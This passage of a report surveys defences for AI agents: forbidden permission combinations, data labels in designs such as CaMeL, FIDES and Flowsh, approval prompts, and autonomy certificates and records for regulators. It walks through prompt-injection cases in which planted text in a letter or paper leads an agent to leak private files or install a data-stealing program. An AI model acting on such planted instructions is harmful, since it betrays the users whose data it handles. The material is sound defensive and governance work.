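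Kirin examined one app at a time, but two apps on the same phone can pass data to each other. An app with few permissions can also trick a more powerful one into acting on its behalf. One remedy is for the phone to track the chain of requests and let the more powerful app use only the first app's permissions. Later tools searched for dangerous pairs of apps. One of them, MR-Droid, covered 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs, according to *When Safe Skills Collide*.

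Software can pool the permissions of everything installed on an agent and check for forbidden combinations each time the user adds a skill. The checker in *When Safe Skills Collide* does this in less than a millisecond per installation. It has to examine the whole set of skills as well as each pair, because three skills together may have a forbidden combination of three permissions that no two of them have.

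Because any list of forbidden combinations may be incomplete, a company could instead approve a few permission sets and reject all others. If it forgot to approve a set, it would block a useful agent rather than admit a dangerous one. This suits a company whose agents do a few standard jobs, but would frustrate someone who often tries new skills.

### Rules for a sequence of actions

A check at installation cannot tell whether an agent with both permissions will use them in a dangerous order. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that suggest sequences should have their own rules. One tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools and found that 302 of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when several tools ran. The other built attacks from sequences of prompts that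 each seemed almost harmless. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models, and the best defence reduced that rate by only 28.8%.

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft give every tool a written policy that states the most sensitive data the tool handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted) and whether the tool sends data outside the organisation. Before a session starts, software combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested and keeps the strictest value for each field. If one tool handles Confidential data and another sends data out, the session does not start. During the session, the software also tracks what the agent reads, and can raise the session's sensitivity label but never lower it. If the agent has read data that must stay inside the organisation and then calls a tool that sends data out, the software ends the session.

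Under a simpler version, the office assistant would need approval to send any message to an outside address after reading private mail. A stranger could have planted an instruction in one of the letters.

| Step | What the assistant does | Session label afterwards | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the public price list to a customer | Public | Allows it |
| 2 | Reads an employee's private mail, including the stranger's letter | Private | Allows it and raises the label |
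| 3 | Writes a summary for the employee | Private | Allows it, because the summary stays inside |
| 4 | Follows the planted instruction and tries to send private letters to the stranger | Private | Holds the message and asks the employee |
| 5 | Tries to send the price list to another customer | Private | Holds the message and asks again |

The assistant has the same permissions throughout. At step 4 the rule stops the leak if the employee refuses. At step 5 it raises a false alarm over the price list, which the assistant could send freely at step 1. This happens because the label is attached to the session, not to the document.

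Schneider and colleagues tested their start-up check on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default mode, which requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data that any of them handles, blocked 95 of the 120 pairs of policies (79.2%) and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser mode without that requirement blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three. These rates do not measure security. Schneider and colleagues say the rates depend on how the catalogue's policies are spread over the four levels, and they did not count how often a refusal would have stopped real work.

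The catalogue's policy for sending email is incompatible with all the others in both modes, so an office assistant that looks something up in the company's internal wiki and emails the answer to anyone could never start.

The second check is more selective, but Schneider and colleagues only demonstrate it on three invented scenarios. In the harmless one, an agent reads public documents, queries a public product catalogue, and posts a summary to Slack. The running check lets it finish because everything it read was public. The start-up check would have refused this combination before the agent read anything, because the policies classify database queries as Confidential and Slack as a tool that sends data out. If a job needs both tools, a company would do better to allow the pair and rely on the record of what the agent has read.

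Schneider and colleagues defend strict rules by arguing that a company can notice and correct a blocked task but cannot take back a leak. This argument is persuasive for a customer database but less so for a price list. They also acknowledge that developers have an incentive to write the most permissive policy that lets their tool run. Too many refusals would strengthen that incentive. They propose that developers write the policies, since developers know the tools best, while a central security team sets minimum levels and audits the results.

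### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control avoids the false alarm at step 5 by labelling the data itself. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, one for who may read a piece of data and one for whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. For example, suppose the employee, the accountant and a customer may read one letter, and the accountant, the customer and a lawyer may read another. Only the accountant and the customer may read a summary of both. If either letter came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

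Two rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as approving a payment, only if the decision was based on trusted data alone. It may send data out if every recipient is entitled to read it, or if the decision to send it was based on trusted data alone. The office assistant could send anyone the price list. It could send a private letter to a new address if its user had asked for that, but not if the suggestion came from a stranger's message.

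A simple version of this scheme soon becomes too strict. Once the model has read one stranger's message, that message might influence all its later decisions, so the assistant could not approve a payment for the rest of the session. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by using two models, following an idea of Willison's from 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains how the parts work together. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send a customer, Smith, the price list for whatever product Smith asked about in their latest letter.

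1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. It fetches the letter, extracts the product, finds the price list and sends it to Smith's address in the customer records.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the name of the product.
3. The software runs the program and attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
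4. Before the message goes out, a policy examines the requested action, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses it.

A hidden instruction in the letter could make the second model name the wrong product, but could not add a step to the program. The labels are necessary because a correct program can still use the wrong data. For instance, if the program took the reply address from the letter, an attacker could supply a different one. The policy can block anything private from being sent there because the address is labeled as coming from the letter.

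Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, hides untrusted text from the planning model in much the same way, but lets the model read hidden text when the task requires it. After that, FIDES treats the session as untrusted. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, whose plan cannot change in response to what the tools return, so an assistant built on CaMeL could not read a letter and then decide what kind of reply it needed.

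### What do the labels cost?

According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier designs of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks than unprotected agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The FIDES paper itself, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reports a modest loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but its usefulness collapsed. Some attacks succeeded when the checks were off. A newer design in the same study, RANDORI, had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

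Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, think such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. The tests required these agents to finish without help, while the unprotected ones acted as though a person had approved everything. Real products ask people to confirm consequential actions, so the researchers count how many approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. By this measure, an agent with even basic information-flow control needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo than an agent without it, and completed no fewer tasks.

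The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and has access to the rules that apply to each tool, so it can account for them when planning. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval.

Prudentia can also ask its user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can read and vouch for the list once instead of approving each job separately. This is safe only if the user reads carefully, because any planted instruction they overlook would then count as trusted. The researchers' count does not cover this risk, since they ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve.

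Labels do not help when the user tells the agent to obey a document. One AgentDojo task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which let an attack succeed when the policy checks were off. Paying a bill raises the same problem, because the user wants the bill to determine the amount and the account. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems leave much the same few cases unsolved, and suggests that these cases reflect a limit of the whole approach. For payments, the company still needs separation of duties, with an approver who checks the account against the supplier records.

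### What a coding agent can reach, and when it must ask

A coding agent usually works through a shell, the program that runs typed commands. One command can read files, start other programs and contact a website, so access to the shell alone can give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions. OpenAI's Codex has one setting for what the agent can reach and another for when it must ask for approval. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar division. A sandbox can limit which files and network addresses its commands reach, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Claude Code as asking before every shell command and showing proposed file edits for review. The survey also found approval requests of some kind in 15 commercial products.

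Both products have also offered ranked modes. In 2025, the Codex sandbox could be read-only, allow changes in the project folder, or give full access, and each setting included everything in the one before. Claude Code's modes ranged from planning without making changes, to asking before each edit, to accepting edits automatically, to skipping all permission checks. A ranking works well here because the user is choosing how much the agent may do without asking. It does not specify which commands are acceptable, so Claude Code also accepted lists of commands to allow or forbid.

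Neither a sandbox nor a request for approval before each command keeps track of what the agent has read. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a web page is usually acceptable unless the address contains confidential data, so a fixed list of permitted websites is either unsafe or too strict. In its example, a user asks an agent to compare related research with a confidential project. One of the papers the agent downloads contains a planted instruction to install a comparison program that would send the project's design file to the attacker. A user who is asked about each command sees a series of ordinary downloads and text searches, and may well approve the installation too.

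Their alternative, Flowsh, is a shell that applies information-flow control. Nobody can reliably predict what a command will do, so Flowsh records which files the command reads as it runs and holds back any changes to files until it has finished. If the changes break a rule, the user can approve or reject them together. Network requests can't be recalled once sent, so Flowsh stops a forbidden request before it leaves, and the agent can then ask the user to allow a second attempt. In the example, the agent downloads and searches the papers without asking, and the user sees only one question, about the installation and the possible leak.

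Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe.

| Tasks | Approvals per completed task | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office-type tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 percentage points lower |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 percentage points lower |

A commercial product probably asks for approval less often than that sandbox did, and leaks more, so Flowsh may avoid fewer approval requests in everyday use. In a separate test without any approvals, none of 19 planted attacks succeeded, even when the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the instruction. That result is much stronger than a low failure rate for one model, because it does not depend on the model resisting the attacks. It does depend on correct labels, and Flowsh will release a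 confidential design file if someone marks it as public.

### Work spread over several sessions or agents

Rules about a single session, like the Rule of Two, can miss an attack spread over several. Schneider and colleagues nevertheless recommend splitting a long job into shorter sessions, each with its own check, when the rules would block the whole job. But a new session starts with the label Public unless someone supplies a stricter one for the data it receives. If the office assistant summarises private letters in one session and passes an unlabelled summary to the next, it could then send the summary anywhere.

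Flowsh avoids this by storing labels with the files. A command that reads a file inherits its restrictions, even in a new conversation or when the command reaches the file by another path. A note that contains a stranger's bank details on Monday would still count as untrusted on Friday. The company would need to keep labels in the same way everywhere its assistant can store text, including calendars and customer records.

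Labels can also disappear when one agent writes to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a team with a database agent, a coordinator and an email agent, each protected by CaMeL. The database agent and the coordinator receive the attacker's text as tool output, so they treat it as untrusted. But the coordinator's message reaches the email agent as a request, which counts as a trusted command. The email agent's planning model therefore reads the planted instruction directly and sends private information to the attacker, even though each agent's own protection is sound.

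Parisel's least autonomy is meant to find such connections before the agents run. It involves working out what each agent could cause through the other agents it can influence. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

To keep the number of connections manageable, Parisel considers only those that reach far enough across the organisation. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, starting from 0 for the whole company. Before the sensitivity factor, the distance is 1/2 if only the company as a whole contains both resources, 1/8 if they share a division, and 1/32 if they share a department within that division. A connection counts when the greatest distance between a resource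 one agent can write to and a resource the other can read reaches a threshold. For agents that exchange messages, all their permissions count. The company's agents then have to meet three conditions.

1. No agent's own permissions, together with those of every agent it can influence, may span more than a fixed distance.
2. Someone must have authorized every connection that counts.
3. No agent may influence another in a way that defeats a control. For example, an agent that requests a release must not be able to influence the agent that decides on it.

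In Parisel's worked example, a requesting agent and a deciding agent both stay within the limit on distance, but the third condition catches them because the requesting agent writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads. A check on individual permissions would have passed both agents.

The threshold can miss the office's payment pair. Suppose one agent creates payments, another approves them, and neither has any permission outside the finance department. The distance between their resources is at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06. Parisel's example uses a threshold of about 0.22, so this connection would not count and the third condition would not apply to it. A lower threshold would include the pair, but somebody would also have to authorize many other connections. The company would do better to check (c) and (d) separately wherever they occur, since two agents in the same office can commit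 fraud as easily as two in different divisions.

Parisel presents least autonomy as an addition to ordinary access control and reports no trial in a real organisation. The method does not account for time or the order of actions, so it can flag a connection that no workflow uses. It is therefore better suited to choosing which agents to review more closely than to blocking them automatically.

### Do people read approval requests?

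Most of these methods leave doubtful cases to a person. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most requests from a coding agent may deserve approval, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The declining attention is more worrying, because an attacker needs only one bad request to be approved.

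Other research suggests the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Another study found that supervising agents that operate a screen helped people avoid manipulative websites, but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. A third study found that displays designed to help people spot an agent's errors faster could also give them false confidence.

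Even an attentive person may be unable to judge an action because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, the information they need may not be in the action itself. A request to send a message to a new address looks the same whether the office assistant has read the price list or the directors' letters. The request should therefore include what the assistant has read and whose text prompted the message. Software that already tracks labels can supply this information, which is another reason to use labels even where a person makes the final decision.

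Some products ask users for fewer, broader approvals. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes how the coding agent Devin asks its user to approve a plan at the start and the finished code at the end. A plan is easier to understand than fifty separate commands, but the user approves it before the agent has read anything that might contain a planted instruction. Approving the plan protects the user only if software then prevents the agent from departing from it, as CaMeL does.

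An organisation can check whether its reviewers catch bad proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they can see its consequences in the request. It also recommends occasional test proposals that contain a serious error, which the software blocks from taking effect. The office could submit a payment to the wrong account, for example, and see whether anyone objects. If reviewers routinely approve such tests, the agent's real autonomy level is higher than its assigned one, so an assistant that the company had placed at level 4 would in practice be paying bills at level 5.

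## How could rules, standards and certificates record what an agent may do?

Software can enforce a company's limits on its own agents, but customers, auditors and regulators depend on what the company writes down. Official and industry texts disagree about what the company should record. Some use an autonomy tier, others call for limits on permissions, and only a few address combinations of permissions.

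### What official and industry texts ask for

Singapore's framework for agentic AI comes close to recommending a permission list. IMDA published it in January 2026 and released the *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May. In the January version, IMDA advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the tools and data it needs, and to record whose authority it is using. As a rule of thumb, users should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA also recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as sending messages or making payments, and before anything unusual for that agent, such as opening a database outside its work.

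IMDA lists factors that make harm more severe and factors that make it more likely, rather than giving agents an overall grade. Access to sensitive data is in the first group, and autonomy is in the second. Access to outside systems is in both, because data can leak to those systems and hidden instructions can come from them. The list therefore includes all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but in separate rows, so a reviewer could fill them in one at a time without noticing that an agent has all three.

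IMDA also recommends taint tracing, in which reviewers map the routes by which untrusted data could move through a system. This makes the combination easier to see. For the method, IMDA refers to a draft of *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the guidelines of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA).

US and Australian security agencies warn in a joint guide that attackers may exploit agents with excessive permissions, and they recommend least privilege from the design stage, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

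NIST is still working out what a standard for agents should contain. *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a programme on agents' security, identity and ability to work with other systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. Its questions cover authorization, delegation, prompt injection and keeping records of actions so that nobody can later deny them (Biometric Update, *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*). According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, there were more than 600 formal responses, and NIST is planning the project.

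Delegation is difficult to record. IMDA points out that current systems for checking identity usually assume a single individual, whereas an agent may serve several people with different permissions or create other agents to help it. A permission list that names only one user would be incomplete for such an agent.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 lists ways agents fail. In Shajari's summary, these include tool misuse, poisoned memory, abuse of privileges and failures that spread from one agent to another. In one example, "Workflow Authorization Drift", a purchasing agent is authorized to make a purchase, its user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase under the old authorization. OWASP recommends checking each action again and using permissions that expire with the task. A company risks the same problem if it only records what its agent could do on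 the day of approval.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief deals with combinations most directly. It describes the lethal trifecta and reports Meta's Rule of Two as one possible safeguard. The Forum thinks the rule may help in higher-risk uses, but warns that it could make agents less useful. The brief is an overview of emerging practices, so it does not oblige anyone to adopt the rule.

Laws usually sort cases into categories and attach duties to each. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their intended use. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. If the company used Assistant 1 to filter job applications, the assistant would count as high-risk even though it can only read, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks,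 unless the system profiles people. Assistant 2 would not be high-risk for paying the company's bills, because that use is not on the list.

This ordering is reasonable for the Act's purpose, since an unfair filter can keep someone from getting a job without changing any data. But a security reviewer cannot tell from the tier what the assistant can access. Providers of high-risk systems must document how their systems interact with other software, so the documentation may include some permissions.

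California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but allows 15 days to report incidents. Both laws rely on the developers' own frameworks, which mostly grade models by ability.

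California's definition of catastrophic risk addresses autonomy by including a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. However, the harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI office assistant that leaked a company's letters would fall far short of that threshold.

| Text | A level? | A list of permissions? | Combinations? |
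|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | No overall level, but it describes degrees of human involvement | Yes, as limits on each agent's tools and data | Partly, through taint tracing |
| NIST's work on agents | Not yet | Under study | Not yet |
| OWASP's agentic list | No | Recommends limits and checks on each action | Partly, for failures that spread between agents |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief | No | Recommends narrow permissions | Yes, the lethal trifecta |
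| EU AI Act | Yes, mainly by use | Not as part of the tier | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A threshold for developers | No | No |

The three laws use tiers or thresholds, while the texts that deal with permissions are voluntary. A company could comply with all three laws without listing what its office assistant may do.

### A certificate for an autonomy level

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue the certificate to the agent's developer. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The certificate would be part of the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

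To obtain one, the developer gives the issuer a working agent for private testing and an "autonomy case". The idea comes from safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. An autonomy case argues that an agent will behave at a given level and no higher. For an office assistant at level 4, it might contain these parts:

- Objective: the assistant never makes a payment without its user's approval.
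- Argument: the payment tool rejects any request that lacks an approval.
- Evidence: logs of test payments, including attempts to avoid the check.
- Scope: this model, with these instructions and tools, in this company's systems.

The issuer then runs its own tests. If the agent behaves as the developer argued, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise, it asks the developer to revise the agent or the case.

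Certificates could help evaluators focus on the parts of an agent that matter most at its level. Evaluators might test long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and how agents at levels 2 and 3 decide to ask their users for help. Certificates could also help people choose agents for a team. In a team of only level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or audit.

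A certificate applies only to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. If any of these changes, the agent may start to work differently with its user. For example, moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may create new tasks for the agent and user to divide. After any such change, the developer must submit an updated agent and autonomy case, although the issuer can review minor changes more quickly.

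The certificate therefore already depends on more than a level. It means something like "at most level 3, with this model, these prompts and these tools, in this environment". If the company gives Assistant 1 a payment tool, the assistant may continue to work at level 5, but its certificate no longer applies until the issuer renews it. Anyone relying on the certificate has to compare the tools it covers with the tools the assistant has now, and cannot do this from the level number alone.

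A tool list can also be too coarse. Suppose the mail tool can write only to known customers, and an administrator changes one setting so that it can write to anyone. A careful issuer could treat the setting as part of the specification, but the model, prompts and tool keep the same names, so a certificate that lists only "mail tool" would still look valid. To prevent this, the certificate would have to name the action, the resource and any conditions, as a permission list does.

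Certificates are also hard to combine. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI agent. Suppose an assistant has a level 4 certificate because its user approves every payment, and the company then makes a level 5 scheduling agent its user. Both agents may still behave as their certificates describe, but no person approves the payments any more. The issuer could prevent this by treating a change of user as a change of environment. The proposal is an early sketch that has not been tried, so a pilot could still settle such details.

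### Autonomy as one entry among eleven

Shajari's authorization protocol, published in November 2026, records an agent's autonomy level separately from the actions it may take. Its record of an agent's current authority has eleven entries: permitted actions, resources, scope, limits on value or risk, autonomy level, delegation rights, required approvals, permitted software environments, operating constraints, obligations and period of validity. The agent may take a consequential action only if the record permits it.

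One record counts as no more permissive than another only if each of its entries is no more permissive than the matching entry in the other. Some pairs of records therefore cannot be ranked, like {a} and {b} in the office assistant example. Suppose the assistant loses the right to create payments and gains the right to write to new customers. Shajari calls this a lateral change, because it narrows the assistant's authority in one respect and widens it in another. If the company used a single level to describe that authority, it would have to report a rise, a fall or no change, and all three would be misleading.

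Whoever authorises an agent also sets a ceiling on its authority. Below this ceiling, the agent's authority can grow or shrink as the evidence about it changes. Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. Last month's test of an agent may still be genuine and unexpired, but may no longer apply if the agent has since learned new skills. Two organisations can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they accept different amounts of risk. An outside certificate could therefore inform a company's decision about what to allow, but not replace it.

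Every change of authority creates a new version number, and each approved action carries the number in force when the system approved it. In Shajari's example, a trading system approves an order under version 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, which creates version 42, so the later version grants less authority. When the order is about to go out, the software rejects it because its version number is out of date, and the agent needs a new decision. The same check would stop the purchase in OWASP's example.

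A standing permission may also not be enough for a particular action. For example, an agent is allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, but the software blocks an $8,000 order because someone has withdrawn the compliance clearance for that order. The agent's general authority to place orders doesn't change.

Shajari tested a prototype in simulated trading. The prototype reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders at a local gateway. The tests did not involve a real broker or any field other than trading. The protocol has no separate entry for forbidden combinations. Its entry for operating constraints could include a rule against {a, b}, but Shajari leaves to future work the case where several agents take individually authorized actions that together cause harm.

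### Utah's acne prescriptions

A medical pilot program in Utah already separates what an AI may do from how closely people check it. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians check its decisions less closely as it treats more patients.

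| Patients | Physician's part | Nearest level, with the physician as user |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves every prescription | 4 |
| From the 101st to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 5 |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | 5 |

The list of treatments is the same at every stage of review. The autonomy level changes once, when the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance. It doesn't change after the 500th patient, when the physician stops reviewing every decision, although mistakes are then more likely to go unnoticed. A useful record must therefore include the review schedule as well as the level.

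Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. That AI covers many more medicines than Nolla's, but it continues existing treatments, while Nolla's starts new ones. Neither set of permissions includes the other, so the number of medicines is a poor measure of which AI has more authority.

A schedule based on patient numbers also needs enough patients to reveal mistakes. If a particular serious mistake occurs independently in 1% of prescriptions, the chance that it would not appear is about 37% among the first 100 patients, but less than 1% among the first 500. The second stage would probably reveal the problem, but only after some patients had received the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for a cream that patients can stop using, but less so for a payment that nobody can reverse. A company that copied this schedule should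 also decide which mistakes would make it require approval in advance again.

### A one-page record for the office assistant

The office assistant's company could write a similar record. Suppose the company wants the assistant to answer customers and prepare payments, but wants employees to approve the payments. The record could begin with the assistant's permissions.

| Action | Resource | Limit | Approval condition |
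|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read mail | The customer-service mailbox, which contains private letters and strangers' messages | The last 30 days | None |
| (b) Send mail, including loading images from outside addresses | Addresses in the customer records | 50 messages a day | An employee must agree if the assistant has read the mailbox during the session |
| (c) Create a payment | Suppliers already on file | €1,000 per payment | None, because an employee decides whether to approve the payment |

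The rest of the page would describe how the assistant may use these permissions and when the record stops applying.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Responsible person | The office manager |
| Agent | Version numbers for the model, instructions and tools |
| Autonomy level | 4 for sending mail after reading the mailbox, 5 for reading mail and creating payments |
| Forbidden combinations | (a) and (b) in one session without approval; (c) and (d) on the same payment |
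| Session limits | Each session ends after one working day, and saved notes keep the restrictions of the mail they came from |
| Delegation limits | The assistant may ask a calendar agent for free dates but may not pass on (b) or (c), and no agent may give an employee's approval |
| Review | Each month, the company sends approvers a test message with a planted error |
| Events that void the record | A new model, instruction or tool; a wider limit or resource; a new agent that can exchange text with the assistant; a planted error that approvers miss; the passing of six months |

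The record does not grant (d), so the assistant cannot approve payments. The rule against combining (c) and (d) is still useful because someone might later add (d) or connect an agent that has it. The autonomy entry contains two levels because the assistant needs approval for some actions and not for others.

The calendar agent shows why the delegation entry matters. Suppose it can send invitations with free-text notes to outside addresses. The assistant could read a private letter and put its contents in a meeting request, which the calendar agent could then send. Together, the two agents would have permissions (a) and (b) without the approval condition. The company could require approval for outside invitations or remove the note field.

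An agent can still do some work after its record is voided. Shajari suggests that, after a relevant change, an organisation might temporarily restrict an agent to making recommendations, or let it keep only the permissions that existing evidence still supports. If the company replaced the model, the assistant could draft replies for employees to send until it had passed new tests. A higher spending limit might affect only permission (c), so the assistant could keep answering mail.

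A written record does not block actions, so the mail server and payment system must enforce the same limits, and the company should regularly compare their settings with the record. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents' actions might in future generate auditable records of inputs, reasons and approvals. Such logs would help an auditor find an employee who approved a message without seeing which letters the assistant had read.

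### Four ways to describe an agent

The record takes more work to write than a level, so it needs some advantage to justify the extra work. The table compares it with three simpler descriptions.

| Description | Can a reader recover the permission set? | Can a reviewer combine two agents' descriptions? | Can a non-specialist use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | No | No | Yes, for a quick idea of the person's role |
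| A profile of several grades | Not in general | Not reliably | Yes, with an explanation of each grade |
| A permission list | Yes | Partly, because the list leaves out approval conditions, delegation and forbidden combinations | If it is short and in plain language |
| The one-page record | Yes, with its conditions | Yes, if both records use the same terms and cover the connections between the agents | Mostly, though security staff may need to explain some entries |

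If the company wanted to connect the office assistant to a finance agent that approves payments, a reviewer could combine the two agents' records in three steps.

1. Pool the permissions of both agents, because they can exchange requests.
2. Keep the approval conditions from both records, and check that neither agent can give an approval that a person is supposed to give.
3. Compare the pooled permissions with both lists of forbidden combinations.

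The pool contains both (c) and (d), so the reviewer would see that the two agents could create and approve the same payment. The company could then require an employee's approval or let the finance agent approve only payments that employees had created. The reviewer could not find the problem from the agents' two autonomy levels, and would find it from their two permission lists only by already knowing the rule against combining (c) and (d).

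If one record uses "send" and another uses "post" for the same action, software comparing them may not recognise the match. Shajari's protocol uses a shared vocabulary of actions for each field. Standards bodies could write such vocabularies for common office tasks, which would help companies compare agents from different suppliers while still choosing which permissions to grant.

### What if the law needs a threshold?

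Lawmakers who accept the case for detailed records may still need a threshold, because a company has to know whether it must arrange an audit and a court has to decide whether the company broke the law. People may also ignore long lists, a weakness that Zheng and colleagues see in complicated frameworks. A regulator with thousands of records could not read each one closely.

Software could instead compute a tier from each record, as it can compute a level from a permission set. For example, a regulator might use three tiers based on a common list of forbidden combinations.

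| Tier | Condition | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent holds no forbidden combination | Keep the record up to date |
| 2 | The agent holds one but cannot use it without a person's approval | Test whether approvers notice errors |
| 3 | The agent can use one without a person's approval | Arrange an outside audit before use |

Assistant 1, which holds only (a), would be in tier 1. The reminder assistant, which holds only (b), would also be in tier 1, although it was hard to place on Zheng and colleagues' scale. The assistant in the draft record would be in tier 2 because it needs approval to send mail after reading the mailbox. Assistant 2 would be in tier 3. Assistant 3 would also be in tier 3, even though it works closely with its user, unless software makes it wait for approval before sending mail or making payments.

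A regulator could use the tier to set different duties for different agents and to decide which records to read first. Software could show the tier and its reason, such as "tier 2 because of (a) and (b)", as briefly and clearly as IMDA recommends for approval requests. Anyone who doubted the tier could recalculate it from the record.

Companies would have an incentive to keep their agents in a low tier. A company might leave a permission out of an agent's record or omit an inconvenient pair of permissions from its list of forbidden combinations. The regulator should therefore set a minimum list of these combinations, and inspectors should check records against the settings of the systems that the agents use.

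Even an accurate tier leaves out details that matter. An agent that can leak mail and an agent that can approve its own payments may both be in tier 3, but they need different safeguards. Two payment agents in the same tier could also do very different amounts of harm if one has a limit of €10 and the other a limit of €10 million. Some permissions, such as the power to delete a company's only copy of its accounts, are dangerous enough to list separately.

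Tiers cannot be combined without the records behind them, just like the "low" grades in the earlier example of merged agents. A public register would therefore need to list permissions as well as tiers, or give inspectors access to the records.

Like a permission list, the tier does not show how likely harm is, and its usefulness depends on how complete the regulator's list of forbidden combinations is. The regulator would need to review incidents, add new combinations to the list, and recompute the tiers of agents already in use.
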